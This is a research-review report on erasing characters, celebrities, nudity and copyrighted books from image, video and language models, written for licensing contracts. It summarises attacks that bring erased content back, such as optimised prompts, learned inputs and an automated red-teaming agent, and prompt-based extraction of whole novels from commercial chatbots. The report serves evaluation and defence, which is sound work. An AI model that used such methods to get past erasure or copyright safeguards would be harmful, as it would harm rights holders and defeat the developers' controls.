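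Results for characters depend heavily on the prompts. After using UCE to remove Stitch from FLUX, Grebe and colleagues found no recognisable Stitch in 100 images generated from prompts that named him. *A Concept is More Than a Word* tested the removal of Mario from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,000 images and five levels of prompt, one of which left out his name. After UCE, the average resemblance was 21.8 per cent of the maximum, against 0.3 per cent for a newer method called ACE. The two studies also used different models and scoring, so the prompts don't explain all of the difference between their UCE results. But a rights holder who sees only the Stitch result could easily overestimate how well UCE removes a character.

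### Damage to similar people and characters

Removing one person tends to damage others, and UCE's algebra shows why. Suppose the developer erases a single name e and, in place of a preservation list, adds a penalty of size λ on any change to the matrix. For some other prompt with encoding q, the edited matrix then gives

W′q = Wq + [(e · q) / (e · e + λ)] × W(a − e)

The dot product e · q measures how much the encoding of the erased name, e, overlaps with the encoding of another prompt, q. The more they overlap, the more the edit shifts that prompt towards the anchor, from no change when they have nothing in common to almost the full shift when they are very similar. Adding q to the preservation list protects it, but the list can't include everyone.

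Grebe and colleagues tested how erasing one person from FLUX affects its images of others. They erased either Albert Einstein or Angela Merkel, then prompted the model for Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The AI judge had recognised all three in every image from the original model. After GEM removed Einstein, the judge recognised them in 83 per cent of images on average. With ESD, the figure was 55 per cent. EraseFlow, an earlier method, removed Merkel completely but left the other three recognisable in only 17 per cent of images. Erasing a character generally did less damage to other characters, although after GEM removed Son Goku, Naruto, another anime hero, was recognisable in only 34 per cent of images.

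Erasing one person can also damage the depiction of another in the same image. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images of two celebrities together, with one of them erased. With UCE, the other celebrity was recognisable in 57 to 59 per cent of images. With the paper's own method, NLCE, the figure was 93 to 97 per cent. This difference would matter a great deal to a studio that licenses a scene with two actors. NLCE first edits the cross-attention layers as a whole to weaken the erased person's encoding and strengthen those of similar concepts. It then suppresses what is left, but only in the regions of the image that still show traces of that person.

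Many methods perform worse as the list of removals grows. Shi and colleagues erased dog breeds, which look as alike as the characters in any cast, and used a classifier to check which other breeds the model could still generate. The table compares the average of two separate single-breed removals with the result of removing ten breeds at once. ESD-x is a version of ESD that retrains only the cross-attention layers, and GLoCE adds a small module for each removed concept.

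| Method | Other breeds recognised, one removed | Other breeds recognised, ten removed | Removed breeds still recognised, ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 53% | 10% | 4% |
| MACE | 44% | 2% | 0.4% |
| ESD-x | 58% | 36% | 25% |
| GLoCE | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| NLCE | 78% | 92% | 27% |

UCE and MACE removed the ten breeds and nearly all the others. GLoCE protected the other breeds but removed very little. NLCE balanced the two best, but more than a quarter of its images of the excluded breeds were still recognisable, which would be a poor result under most contracts. Its retention of other breeds rose with the longer list, probably because it applies only the edits that match the prompt when there are several removals.

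Celebrities seem easier to separate from one another than dogs are. In tests by Farashah and colleagues, TEA kept 89.7 per cent of the other celebrities recognisable after one removal and 82.6 per cent after ten, compared with 89.8 per cent for the unaltered model. GLoCE stayed closer to the original, but it left more of the removed people recognisable than TEA did and made generation about 20 per cent slower.

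The choice of anchor, the concept substituted for the erased one, also affects the damage. When Wójcik and colleagues erased particular cat breeds and used "cat" as the anchor, the suppression spread to all the breeds, so they switched to "animal". Erasing nudity also changed some pictures of nude-coloured lipstick and naked mole rats. A developer that removes Disney's character Stitch should probably check whether requests about sewing still work.

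This matters for licences that allow a character but exclude the performer. The encodings of "Han Solo" and "Harrison Ford" probably overlap, since captions often put the two names together. Erasing Ford could therefore degrade the drawings of Han Solo that the developer has paid to offer. Putting Han Solo on the preservation list would protect those drawings but might also bring back Ford's face. None of the experiments described here tested such a pair, so the parties would have to test it themselves.

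### Newer image models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX estimate a direction from noise to image, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 estimates the noise itself. ESD's formula carries over, with the direction in place of the noise. The layout of the network is a bigger obstacle to erasure. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. It processes words and image patches together, so a method like UCE has no obvious matrix to edit.

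The newer models also use a text encoder called T5, which represents whole sentences better than single words. Fan and colleagues searched its vocabulary for the nearest neighbours of "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that choose what to erase or protect by measuring distances between encoded words therefore work less well with these models.

Published results for UCE on FLUX disagree sharply. Using simple prompts for nudity, Grebe and colleagues found it in 77 of 100 images from the original model and 73 after UCE. UCE also affected ordinary images less than any other method they tried. In tests by Fan and colleagues, UCE removed more nudity than any other method, cutting detections of exposed body parts from 605 to 173, but it also harmed image quality the most. The two teams presumably adapted the method differently. A contract that requires a developer to "apply UCE" would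 do little to determine the result.

There is little evidence about removing named people from newer models. TEA's celebrity results and UnHype's hundred removals all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Farashah and colleagues tested nudity and painting styles on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but both they and Wójcik and colleagues tested only nudity on FLUX. The best direct evidence comes from Grebe and colleagues, who removed two people and two characters from FLUX, one at a time. They also removed Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3.5, where he remained recognisable in two images out of 100 with GEM, six with ESD and none with EraseFlow. However, EraseFlow again suppressed other characters too, leaving them recognisable only 31 per cent of the time on average, compared with 90 per cent for GEM.

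### Video

A video model links its frames so that a face or a coat looks the same from one moment to the next. Those links can also bring back erased content, so a clip may start without it and show it a second later. Fan and colleagues compared several methods on 129-frame clips from Open-Sora 2, an open video model of the newer design, including VideoEraser, which steers each generation without retraining the model, and T2VUnlearning, which retrains it. Their own method, EraseAnything++, trains the model to keep the erased content out of the first frame and then extends the suppression through the layers that connect the frames.

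| Model | Frames with nudity | Videos with real motion | Clean openings followed by nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Open-Sora 2 | 58.6% | 57.6% | not reported |
| VideoEraser | 21.5% | 19.4% | 12.5% |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.7% | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| EraseAnything++ | 17.3% | 55.8% | 7.2% |

VideoEraser removed almost as much nudity as the others, but many of its videos barely moved. It still scored highest on a common measure of smooth motion, because nearly identical frames contain almost no jerky movement. Measuring the amount of motion in videos, like measuring the share of faces in still images, can show when a method looks effective because it has stopped doing what the user asked for.

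The last column covers videos with no nudity in the first tenth of their frames and gives the share that showed some later. This share rose from 7.2 to 23.6 per cent when Fan and colleagues left out the part of their method that spreads the suppression across frames. Checking only the opening frames would miss these failures. The first column counts frames, so for every method it understates the failures that matter to a rights holder. If each of 100 clips showed an actor's face in 5 per cent of its frames, the column would show 5 per cent, although every clip would break the contract.

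Fan and colleagues' video tests cover nudity, violence and other harmful scenes, and everyday objects, but not named actors or cartoon characters. The tests score only the pictures, so they do not show whether a model can be stopped from reproducing voices, which Disney's agreement with OpenAI, for example, excluded along with faces.

### Closed commercial models

All these experiments used models with downloadable weights, because the methods need access to the weights. FLUX.1 [dev], the version tested, is one of the closer stand-ins for a commercial product because it was trained from a commercial model, FLUX.1 [pro], as a copy that needs less computation. No one outside the companies that run the largest paid services knows how well erasure would work on their models or how much it would damage them.

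Testing such a service from outside doesn't show why it fails to produce a person's likeness. If a request for Tom Hanks produces a stranger, the developer may have erased Hanks from the weights, left him out of the training data, or added software that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model. To verify a promise about the weights, a rights holder therefore needs the developer's records or a tester who can run the model without the surrounding software.

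## Testing whether erased content can be brought back

A model that no longer draws a character when someone types his name may still draw him in response to another input. The inputs a person can try depend on their access to the model.

Anyone with prompt-only access can try paraphrases, indirect prompts and adversarial prompts, though someone else may have to find the adversarial ones. Some programs that optimise adversarial prompts need the erased model's weights and others work without the model, but both produce text that can be typed in. A learned input is a set of numbers used in place of words. Finding one requires the weights, and using it requires a way to feed it to the model without going through the text box. Other tests start from an image or a half-finished generation instead of pure noise, which normally requires control of the generating program.

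### Paraphrases and indirect prompts

Xue and colleagues used ESD to erase objects and characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They made 100 images of each using indirect prompts that a language model suggested. Aeroplanes came back in 94 images, dogs in 90 and birds in 76, but Mickey Mouse appeared in none and Superman in one. This is probably because people can ask for an aeroplane in many ways, whereas captions of Mickey Mouse nearly always use his name.

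That result is encouraging for a film studio, but it covers only two characters and one erasure method. In the earlier test, which used UCE to remove Mario and included some prompts that didn't name him, the average resemblance was still about a fifth of the maximum.

Erasing one word can leave related words almost unaffected. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how far the model's noise estimates moved for related words. The estimate for "naked" moved a long way, while those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed little. Without any attack, the model still produced nudity for 20.4 per cent of the test prompts. An actor's name also has related terms, such as his roles, his films and the people he often appears with, so a test that uses only the name leaves out much of what fans would type.

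### Optimised prompts and learned inputs

In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, RECE, repeats UCE's edit against inputs that bring the content back. Another, the paper's own method, BARRIER, limits how far the edit can change the model's response to other content. The table shows the share of attempts that produced nudity.

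| Model | No attack | Prompts made without the weights | Prompts optimised on the weights | Learned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.7% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| UCE | 20.0% | 35.8% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 35.8% | 43.2% | 86.3% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 5.3% | 41.9% | 66.3% |
| RECE | 4.2% | 9.5% | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| BARRIER | 3.2% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 13.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 66.3% |
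| STEREO | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Without an attack, ESD and STEREO perform almost equally well. When an attacker uses a learned input, the erased content returns in 86 per cent of attempts with ESD and 4 per cent with STEREO. A rights holder who saw only the results without an attack could not tell which model to prefer.

AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, resists both prompt attacks. It does no better against the learned input than MACE, which had no such training, and does worse than RECE. STEREO's training searches for learned inputs, so its low score in the last column is roughly what its designers aimed for. Miksa and colleagues expected both methods to do well against attacks they were trained to resist. A defence's score against an attack its designers had in mind is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against a different one.

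BARRIER is a partial exception to the pattern, since it had no adversarial training yet let through only 13.7 per cent of the learned-input attempts. It did much worse against prompts optimised using the model's weights, which is surprising because learned inputs allow a wider search than word prompts do. RECE shows the same reversal on a smaller scale. An attack may fail because its search got stuck rather than because the content is unrecoverable, so a tester needs several attacks even if one seems stronger in theory.

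The low figures are also based on few images. If the test used 95 prompts, as most of the percentages suggest, STEREO's 4.2 per cent is four images, and the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent. The difference between STEREO and AdvUnlearn on the prompt attacks is too small to matter, but the 62-point gap on the learned input does matter.

That gap also appears in another team's tests and for other content. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, used a learned-input attack on models with nudity, Van Gogh's style or garbage trucks erased. It succeeded in 67.7, 54.9 and 91.3 per cent of attempts against AdvUnlearn, and in 5.4, 16.9 and 9.8 per cent against STEREO. The gap was widest for garbage trucks. After erasure with an older method, which retrains the model to replace the target with something more general, the model produced no trucks on direct request and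 only 3.1 per cent of optimised prompts succeeded, but the learned input brought trucks back in 92.7 per cent of attempts.

Success rates from different papers are much harder to compare. Under the same kind of attack with optimised prompts, models treated with AdvUnlearn produced nudity in 3.4 per cent of attempts according to Miksa and colleagues, 5.4 per cent according to Saha and colleagues, 23.2 per cent according to Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *TINA+* (2026) and 64.8 per cent according to Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model already produced nudity for 15.5 per cent of prompts before any attack, compared with 1.1 per cent in the table above, so the teams presumably used different prompts or different versions of AdvUnlearn.

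The recogniser probably contributes too. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team as *TINA+*, replaced the usual nudity detector with a vision-language model because the detector raised so many false alarms. A developer that quotes "3.4 per cent" from a paper tells a rights holder little about its own product.

### A newer image model

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested nudity erasure on FLUX with three sets of adversarial prompts made without access to the model's weights. The unaltered model produced nudity for 87 to 88 per cent of the prompts. The rate fell to 62 to 66 per cent after UCE, 33 to 41 per cent after ESD, and 24 to 29 per cent after EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX. These attacks required no more access than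 an ordinary user has, so the results count against relying on any one of these edits in a public service.

Editing two parts of the model worked far better than editing one. HiRM, the paper's method, changes the text encoder but not the image generator, and on its own it let through 38 to 44 per cent. When Lee and colleagues combined it with EraseAnything, which changes the generator, the rate fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. A standard measure of how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts did not change.

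Such combinations can still damage other content. In a separate experiment, the team combined a HiRM edit to erase nudity with another method's erasure of 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities the model was meant to keep fell from 88.5 to 79.3 per cent. In this experiment, the team tested attacks on the nudity erasure but not on the celebrity erasure.

### Starting from an image

An attack can also rely mainly on something other than the prompt to supply the content. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), by Kevin Lu and colleagues, includes two tests of this kind. One gives the erased model a picture that the original model has half finished, and the other adds noise while the picture is forming. Lee and colleagues ran both tests on a version of HiRM and compared the results with those from the 2025 paper.

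The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target object. The ten targets were everyday objects such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. The last column shows how well each model could still draw things it was supposed to keep.

| Method | Erased object, half-finished start | Erased object, added noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
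| ESD-x | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| HiRM | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |

STEREO again best resisted attempts to bring back erased content, but its model drew other objects recognisably only about half the time, 22 percentage points less often than UCE's. Most of this loss doesn't show up in the usual quality score, FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures (lower is better). In the nudity tests by Miksa and colleagues, STEREO's FID was 15.7, only modestly worse than the unaltered model's 14.1. FID uses thousands of captions of ordinary scenes, so it can miss a model's failure to draw particular things. A studio that licenses 200 characters and excludes one would care much more about whether the model can still draw the other 199 than about its FID.

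HiRM preserved other objects best and still resisted both tests fairly well, which suggests that making erasure harder to reverse does not always damage other content to the same degree. But HiRM has passed fewer tests than STEREO. The HiRM paper did not test attacks that use learned inputs, and prompts optimised using the model's weights still brought back nudity in 19 per cent of attempts.

Starting from a half-finished image also has a weakness as a test, because the original model may already have drawn part of the erased object before the erased model takes over. The 43 per cent success rate therefore shows that UCE's model can often complete a church, but not that it can draw one from nothing.

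*M-ErasureBench* (2026), a benchmark by Ju-Hsuan Weng and colleagues, tests erasure methods with ordinary text, learned inputs, and starting points derived from images. Xue and colleagues report its finding that many methods that succeed on text prompts fail when the attacker can also use the other two. Both tables here show the same pattern, with STEREO as the main exception.

### Faces and characters

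Few of these attacks have targeted the likenesses that entertainment contracts protect. In the main result for faces, Xiang and colleagues used methods that require access to the model weights to recover celebrity identities from models that had resisted every prompt attack in the trial.

For characters, the most detailed evidence comes from STACE, an automated tester built by Xue and colleagues. One language model proposes a strategy using a library of research summaries. A second flags proposals that are unoriginal, vague or impossible to run. A third writes the code and repairs it if it crashes. A vision-language model then checks the pictures and counts a match only when its confidence is at least 80 per cent, which probably excludes some borderline resemblances. A summary of what worked goes into the next round, and the main experiments ran for ten rounds.

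After ESD had erased both characters, STACE brought Superman back in 17 of 100 images and Mickey Mouse in 20. Four testers that only wrote prompts produced at most three images of either character. A fixed set of tests from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* produced 11 and 12. STACE can run its own code on a copy of the model, so its 20 per cent is a better guide to what a customer with the weights could do without retraining than to what a user at a text box could do.

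The erasure method mattered a great deal, though not consistently. The table shows how many of STACE's ten strategies produced the character at least once. SPM adds a small module to block the erased content, while SalUn retrains the weights that most affect it.

| Method | Mickey Mouse | Superman |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ESD, longer training | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MACE | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
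| SPM | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SalUn | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| UCE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All ten strategies failed against UCE in this case, which is unexpected for an edit that takes two seconds, especially as all ten brought back nudity after UCE had erased it. The paper's discussion omits this result and names only Superman under MACE as a case where STACE found nothing. The MACE result is weaker evidence, because four of the ten strategies never ran successfully against it, while all ten ran against UCE. Even so, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent for strategies of this kind.

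Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper's results for strategies and for images cannot all come from the same runs. For Van Gogh's style, for example, STACE succeeded with 70 per cent of its strategies but in 90 per cent of its images, which is impossible if each strategy made ten images. Either the results vary considerably from run to run or one of the figures is wrong.

STACE is at least cheap to repeat. Xue and colleagues put the average cost of a successful strategy at about 19 cents in language model fees. A rights holder with access to the weights could afford to try hundreds of strategies for each protected character, and would learn far more than from ten.

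### Removal or blocking

Researchers disagree about whether erasure removes a model's ability to draw the content or only blocks the usual route from words to picture. Xiang and colleagues argue that current methods mostly block that route, citing attacks that use no text. One such attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 68 per cent of attempts on AdvUnlearn's model and 46 per cent on STEREO's, although prompts had almost entirely failed on both. The rate for the unaltered model was 76 per cent. They reason that if erasure had removed the style, an attack without text should not have recovered it so often.

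The attack starts from a picture of what it is trying to recover, so some of the recovered content could come from that picture and not from the model. This happened in the team's own control experiment, where an earlier version of the attack "recovered" a celebrity's face in 88 per cent of attempts from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. *TINA+* adds a constraint that rules out such false recoveries, and its recovery rate on the random network was zero.

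That answers the objection in its simplest form. But a random network is a weak control because it cannot draw any face. A stronger control would be a model trained on faces in general but not on this celebrity. If the attack could make that model reconstruct a photograph of someone absent from its training data, success on an erased celebrity would be little evidence that the model retained her likeness. Attacks that produce new pictures of her, in poses and settings the attacker did not supply, would be more convincing evidence.

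The results for learned inputs also support the blocking view. A garbage truck that never appears on request but returns in nine out of ten attempts with a learned input was probably in the weights all along. An attacker can fit a learned input to example pictures, so the input carries some information of its own, but it is small compared with the model and seems unlikely to supply a whole truck in many different scenes.

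Some methods may remove more than others. *VisualErase* retrains the model on pairs of pictures, one with the unwanted content and one with it edited out. It trains both with and without a prompt, so it acts on more than the link between words and images. Across seven attacks, including the one without text, Xiang and colleagues report maximum success rates of 0 per cent for Van Gogh's style, 8 per cent for one celebrity and 0.1 per cent for nudity. The training used no examples produced by attacks, which counts in its favour, but its designers knew the attacks because they had invented one of them.

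These results could mean that *VisualErase* has removed the style, or only that it blocks the seven attacks tested. If the style is gone, new attacks should fail too; otherwise, an eighth may succeed, as the learned input did against AdvUnlearn. Repeating the same seven attacks cannot settle which is true. Current tests can therefore disprove a contract's claim that a model "no longer contains" an actor's likeness, but they cannot confirm it.

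### Whether blocking is enough for a hosted service

A developer can reply that the dispute hardly matters if users have prompt-only access, because they cannot supply learned inputs or half-finished generations. On this view, the developer complies with the contract if no prompt produces the actor's face, even if someone with the weights could still recover the face. The rights holder bargained over pictures and has no particular interest in what the weights contain.

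The evidence supports this reply. Testers who could only write prompts rarely got Mickey Mouse or Superman out of a model treated with ESD, although ESD is not a robust method. Xiang and colleagues used ESD and STEREO to erase three celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried five kinds of adversarial prompt. Against STEREO, all five failed for every celebrity. With 50 test cases per celebrity, no successes would rule out only success rates above about 6 per cent, but the result is still much better than most methods achieve.

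The ESD results are less reassuring. Prompts made without the weights recovered a celebrity in up to 12 per cent of attempts, and a user who can retry needs only one success. Prompts optimised on the weights succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts. Because these prompts are text, somebody with a copy of the weights can find one and post it online for anyone with an account to use. If the developer has never released the weights, an attacker would need a leak or a public model similar enough for the same prompts to work on both. The FLUX results show that prompts made without the erased model's weights can succeed often enough to be a problem.

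Many services also accept a reference picture along with the prompt. A user who uploads an actor's photograph and asks for changes has more control than one who can only type a prompt, though much less than the testers had in the experiments that started from a half-finished image. None of the tests described here measured what such a user could achieve, so a developer that allows uploads cannot rely on the text-only results.

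Blocking may therefore be enough for a hosted service if the developer chooses a method like STEREO, tests it with optimised prompts, keeps the weights private and accepts the damage to other content. Once a customer holds the weights, blocking is not enough even before any retraining, because the customer can use every recovery method in this section.

These results come from a narrow set of experiments. Most of the success rates concern nudity, objects or painting styles on the old Stable Diffusion 1.4. The likeness results cover a handful of celebrities and two cartoon or comic-book characters on the same model, and none of the attacks targeted a video model or a voice. The nudity results are a poor guide to faces, because nudity can appear on any body in any scene and so can be produced in many ways, whereas a likeness belongs to one person. That could make a face easier to block, as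 the indirect prompts for Mickey Mouse suggest, but a single recognisable picture of the protected person is enough for a breach.

Newer models could be harder or easier to protect. When Xue and colleagues moved from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the larger SDXL, the average share of successful strategies fell from 68 to 32.5 per cent. Xiang and colleagues erased parachutes from PixArt, a model built on a newer type of network. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but the researchers' attack without text recovered them in 42 of 50 attempts.

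## Removing lyrics, books and facts from a language model

A contract that excludes a novel from a language model's output could require at least four things of the model: not repeating passages word for word, not paraphrasing them closely, keeping the novel's characters out of new stories, or showing no knowledge of the book at all. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the rest, so the parties need to specify which they mean.

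Word-for-word copying is the easiest to check, because a program can compare the output with the book. The check needs a minimum length, since any two novels share short phrases. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual scientific threshold as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Coincidence can't reasonably explain a match longer than that. The threshold would be a poor limit for lyrics, because an entire chorus can be shorter.

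A check for matching passages also misses paraphrase. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue *A Game of Thrones* from a short extract. None of the result counted as copied text, but it retold the scene in which Ser Waymar faces the creatures called the Others, with the book's names and much of its action. Similarity scores have the same weakness, because a model can reword what it has memorized, as *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out.

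A ban on knowledge of a work is the broadest restriction, and few rights holders need it. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, and a bookseller's chatbot has to be able to name a book's author. A ban on copied passages is narrower and still allows the model to write fan fiction. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), existing unlearning benchmarks concentrate on verbatim recall, so a model can pass them and still produce such derived work.

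### The Harry Potter experiment

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made the first well-known attempt to remove a series of novels from a language model, in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 further on the books and noted which words it favoured more strongly than before, since those words were probably specific to Harry Potter. They then retrained the original model to prefer more generic continuations. Afterwards it completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon", and in another completion it wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball.

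Other researchers soon found that the model still knew about the series. According to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), it readily gave facts about Harry Potter when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes repeated mentions of the series in fewer than a dozen trials. These tests mostly recovered facts rather than passages, so they show that the model would not satisfy a ban on knowledge of the series but provide little evidence about whether it could still recite the books.

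The retraining also made the model generate false statements. Examples in *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) include statements that J.K. Rowling did not write the Harry Potter series and that Chris Moriarty wrote *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. An author might object more to such errors than to an accurate summary. A contract that requires a book's removal from a model should therefore also specify how the model may answer questions about it.

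### What the main methods train a model to do

Most later methods also retrain the model, but with a different objective. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to a passage y after a prompt x. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

log P(y | x)

on average over the material to forget. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective keeps pushing long after the model has become unable to produce the passage. Since the same weights also handle other text, the model can lose its general ability, which researchers call catastrophic collapse.

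*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a more stable objective, NPO. It adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but keeps only the worse ones. Let r be the passage's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive setting. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same training step as gradient ascent, multiplied by

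2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and approaches zero as the passage becomes less likely. With β = 0.9, the setting in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the multiplier falls to about 0.22 when the passage is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to below 0.005 when it is a thousandth as likely. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

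NPO can practically stop changing the model before it has removed a lyric. Suppose the original model gives each correct token of a 200-token song a probability of 0.99, and NPO lowers that to 0.9. If the developer applies the formula to the song as a whole, r is about five in a billion, and training has practically stopped. But each correct token is still by far the most likely, so a program that always picks the most likely token would print the entire song. SimNPO, a later variant, reduces this problem by adjusting for the length of the passage.

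A third method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Write h(x) for these numbers at a chosen layer when the model reads a text x to be forgotten, h(p) for the numbers when it reads a text p to be kept, and h₀ for the original model's numbers. RMU minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(p) − h₀(p)‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push and α sets how strongly to protect other text. The first term replaces the meaning of the unwanted text with noise, so the later layers receive little usable information about it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call this kind of method obfuscation. It makes the model unreliable on the subject, whereas a model never trained on the book would behave normally but lack the information.

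### How researchers measure forgetting

The 2024 benchmark TOFU uses facts about 200 invented authors. The tester trains a model on them, tries to remove some, and compares the probabilities it gives to correct and incorrect answers with those from a model that never saw the removed facts. The second model shows how the first should behave if the removal worked. Nobody can know this for a famous novel without training another model. But TOFU's few thousand recently added facts are probably easier to remove than a book that thousands of web pages discuss.

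MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores verbatim recall and knowledge separately. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in the test on the books, gradient ascent reduced the model's score for knowledge it should have kept to zero, even with added terms to protect that knowledge. Versions of NPO and SimNPO removed only part of the target material. After unlearning, the model still scored 54.4 out of 100 for verbatim recall of that material with one NPO version, and 46.9 for knowledge of it with one SimNPO version.

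A model that scores well on ordinary questions after unlearning can still reveal the information under adversarial prompts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested three preference-based methods (NPO, SimNPO and AltPO) and RMU on TOFU. The preference-based methods scored consistently well on the standard measure of forgetting, while RMU's scores varied more. Adversarial prompts then recovered the information in 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of attempts on average, depending on the method, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model before unlearning. The test covered 1 per cent of TOFU, or about 40 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

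Translated questions produced far fewer leaks. In seven languages other than English, only 2.95 per cent of answers shared enough wording with the correct answer to count. The Russian test of the Harry Potter model seems to conflict with this result, but the difference may come from the training data. The TOFU model was trained on English text alone about its invented authors, whereas Llama 2 was probably trained on text about Harry Potter in many languages. Matching words is also a poor way to detect a translated fact, so the lower figure offers little reassurance to a publisher with international bestsellers.

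Asking each question only once can also understate leakage. *Leak@k: Unlearning Does Not Make LLMs Forget Under Probabilistic Decoding* (2025) argues that answers that were supposedly removed can return when the model picks tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. Each repeated answer is an independent draw, so even a small chance of a leak per answer adds up quickly.

Some newer tests look beyond direct answers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes multi-hop questions, which require connecting several facts. A model that doesn't name an author's home town when asked might still use it to work out her country. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examines hidden states (the internal representations that RMU changes) and finds that existing methods leave behind knowledge they were meant to remove. Its method, PARS, trains the model against a probe designed to read that knowledge from the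 hidden states, much as TEA trains an image model's text encoder against a discriminator.

A low recall score doesn't show that the developer changed the model. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried the Harry Potter task using prompts and filters, without changing the weights. Asked about Hermione's time-travel device, the model replied that it had "never heard of such a thing, Hermione", which the test counted as successful unlearning. Yoon and colleagues add that a score of zero can be a bad sign. A model never trained on the book would still guess some answers correctly, so one that gets none right is probably refusing to answer.

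A measure that is stricter than the contract can also make an unlearning method look worse than it should. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tests four unlearning methods and counts a leak whenever a reply contains at least one correct reference to the series. That measure suits a contract that bans any knowledge of the series, but a publisher that cares only about copied passages would ignore most of those leaks.

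Repeated removals add to the damage, as they do in image models. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that removing several Harry Potter books one after another greatly reduced the model's general ability with most methods. The books share so much that removing one affects the next. The paper's method limited the damage. Even so, a developer that expects new requests from publishers every month should test a long series of removals before promising to carry them out.

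### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Removal is more urgent the more text a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token.

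Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. But for the first Harry Potter novel, the extractable passages covered about 96 per cent of the text, and those the model had at least an even chance of producing covered 43 per cent. For *Sandman Slim*, by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4 per cent. A developer's statement that its model rarely repeats its training data may therefore be true but give no assurance to the copyright owner of a bestseller.

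Llama 3.1 70B could also produce the whole of the first Harry Potter book from its opening few words, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. This required control over how the model chose each token, which people with the weights have but ordinary chatbot users don't. Coverage also depended heavily on the length of the test prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

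Ahmed and colleagues asked whether commercial services could prevent this. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books from four models through prompts alone, supplying only a short opening extract. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Adversarial prompts needed | Cost of extraction |
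|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

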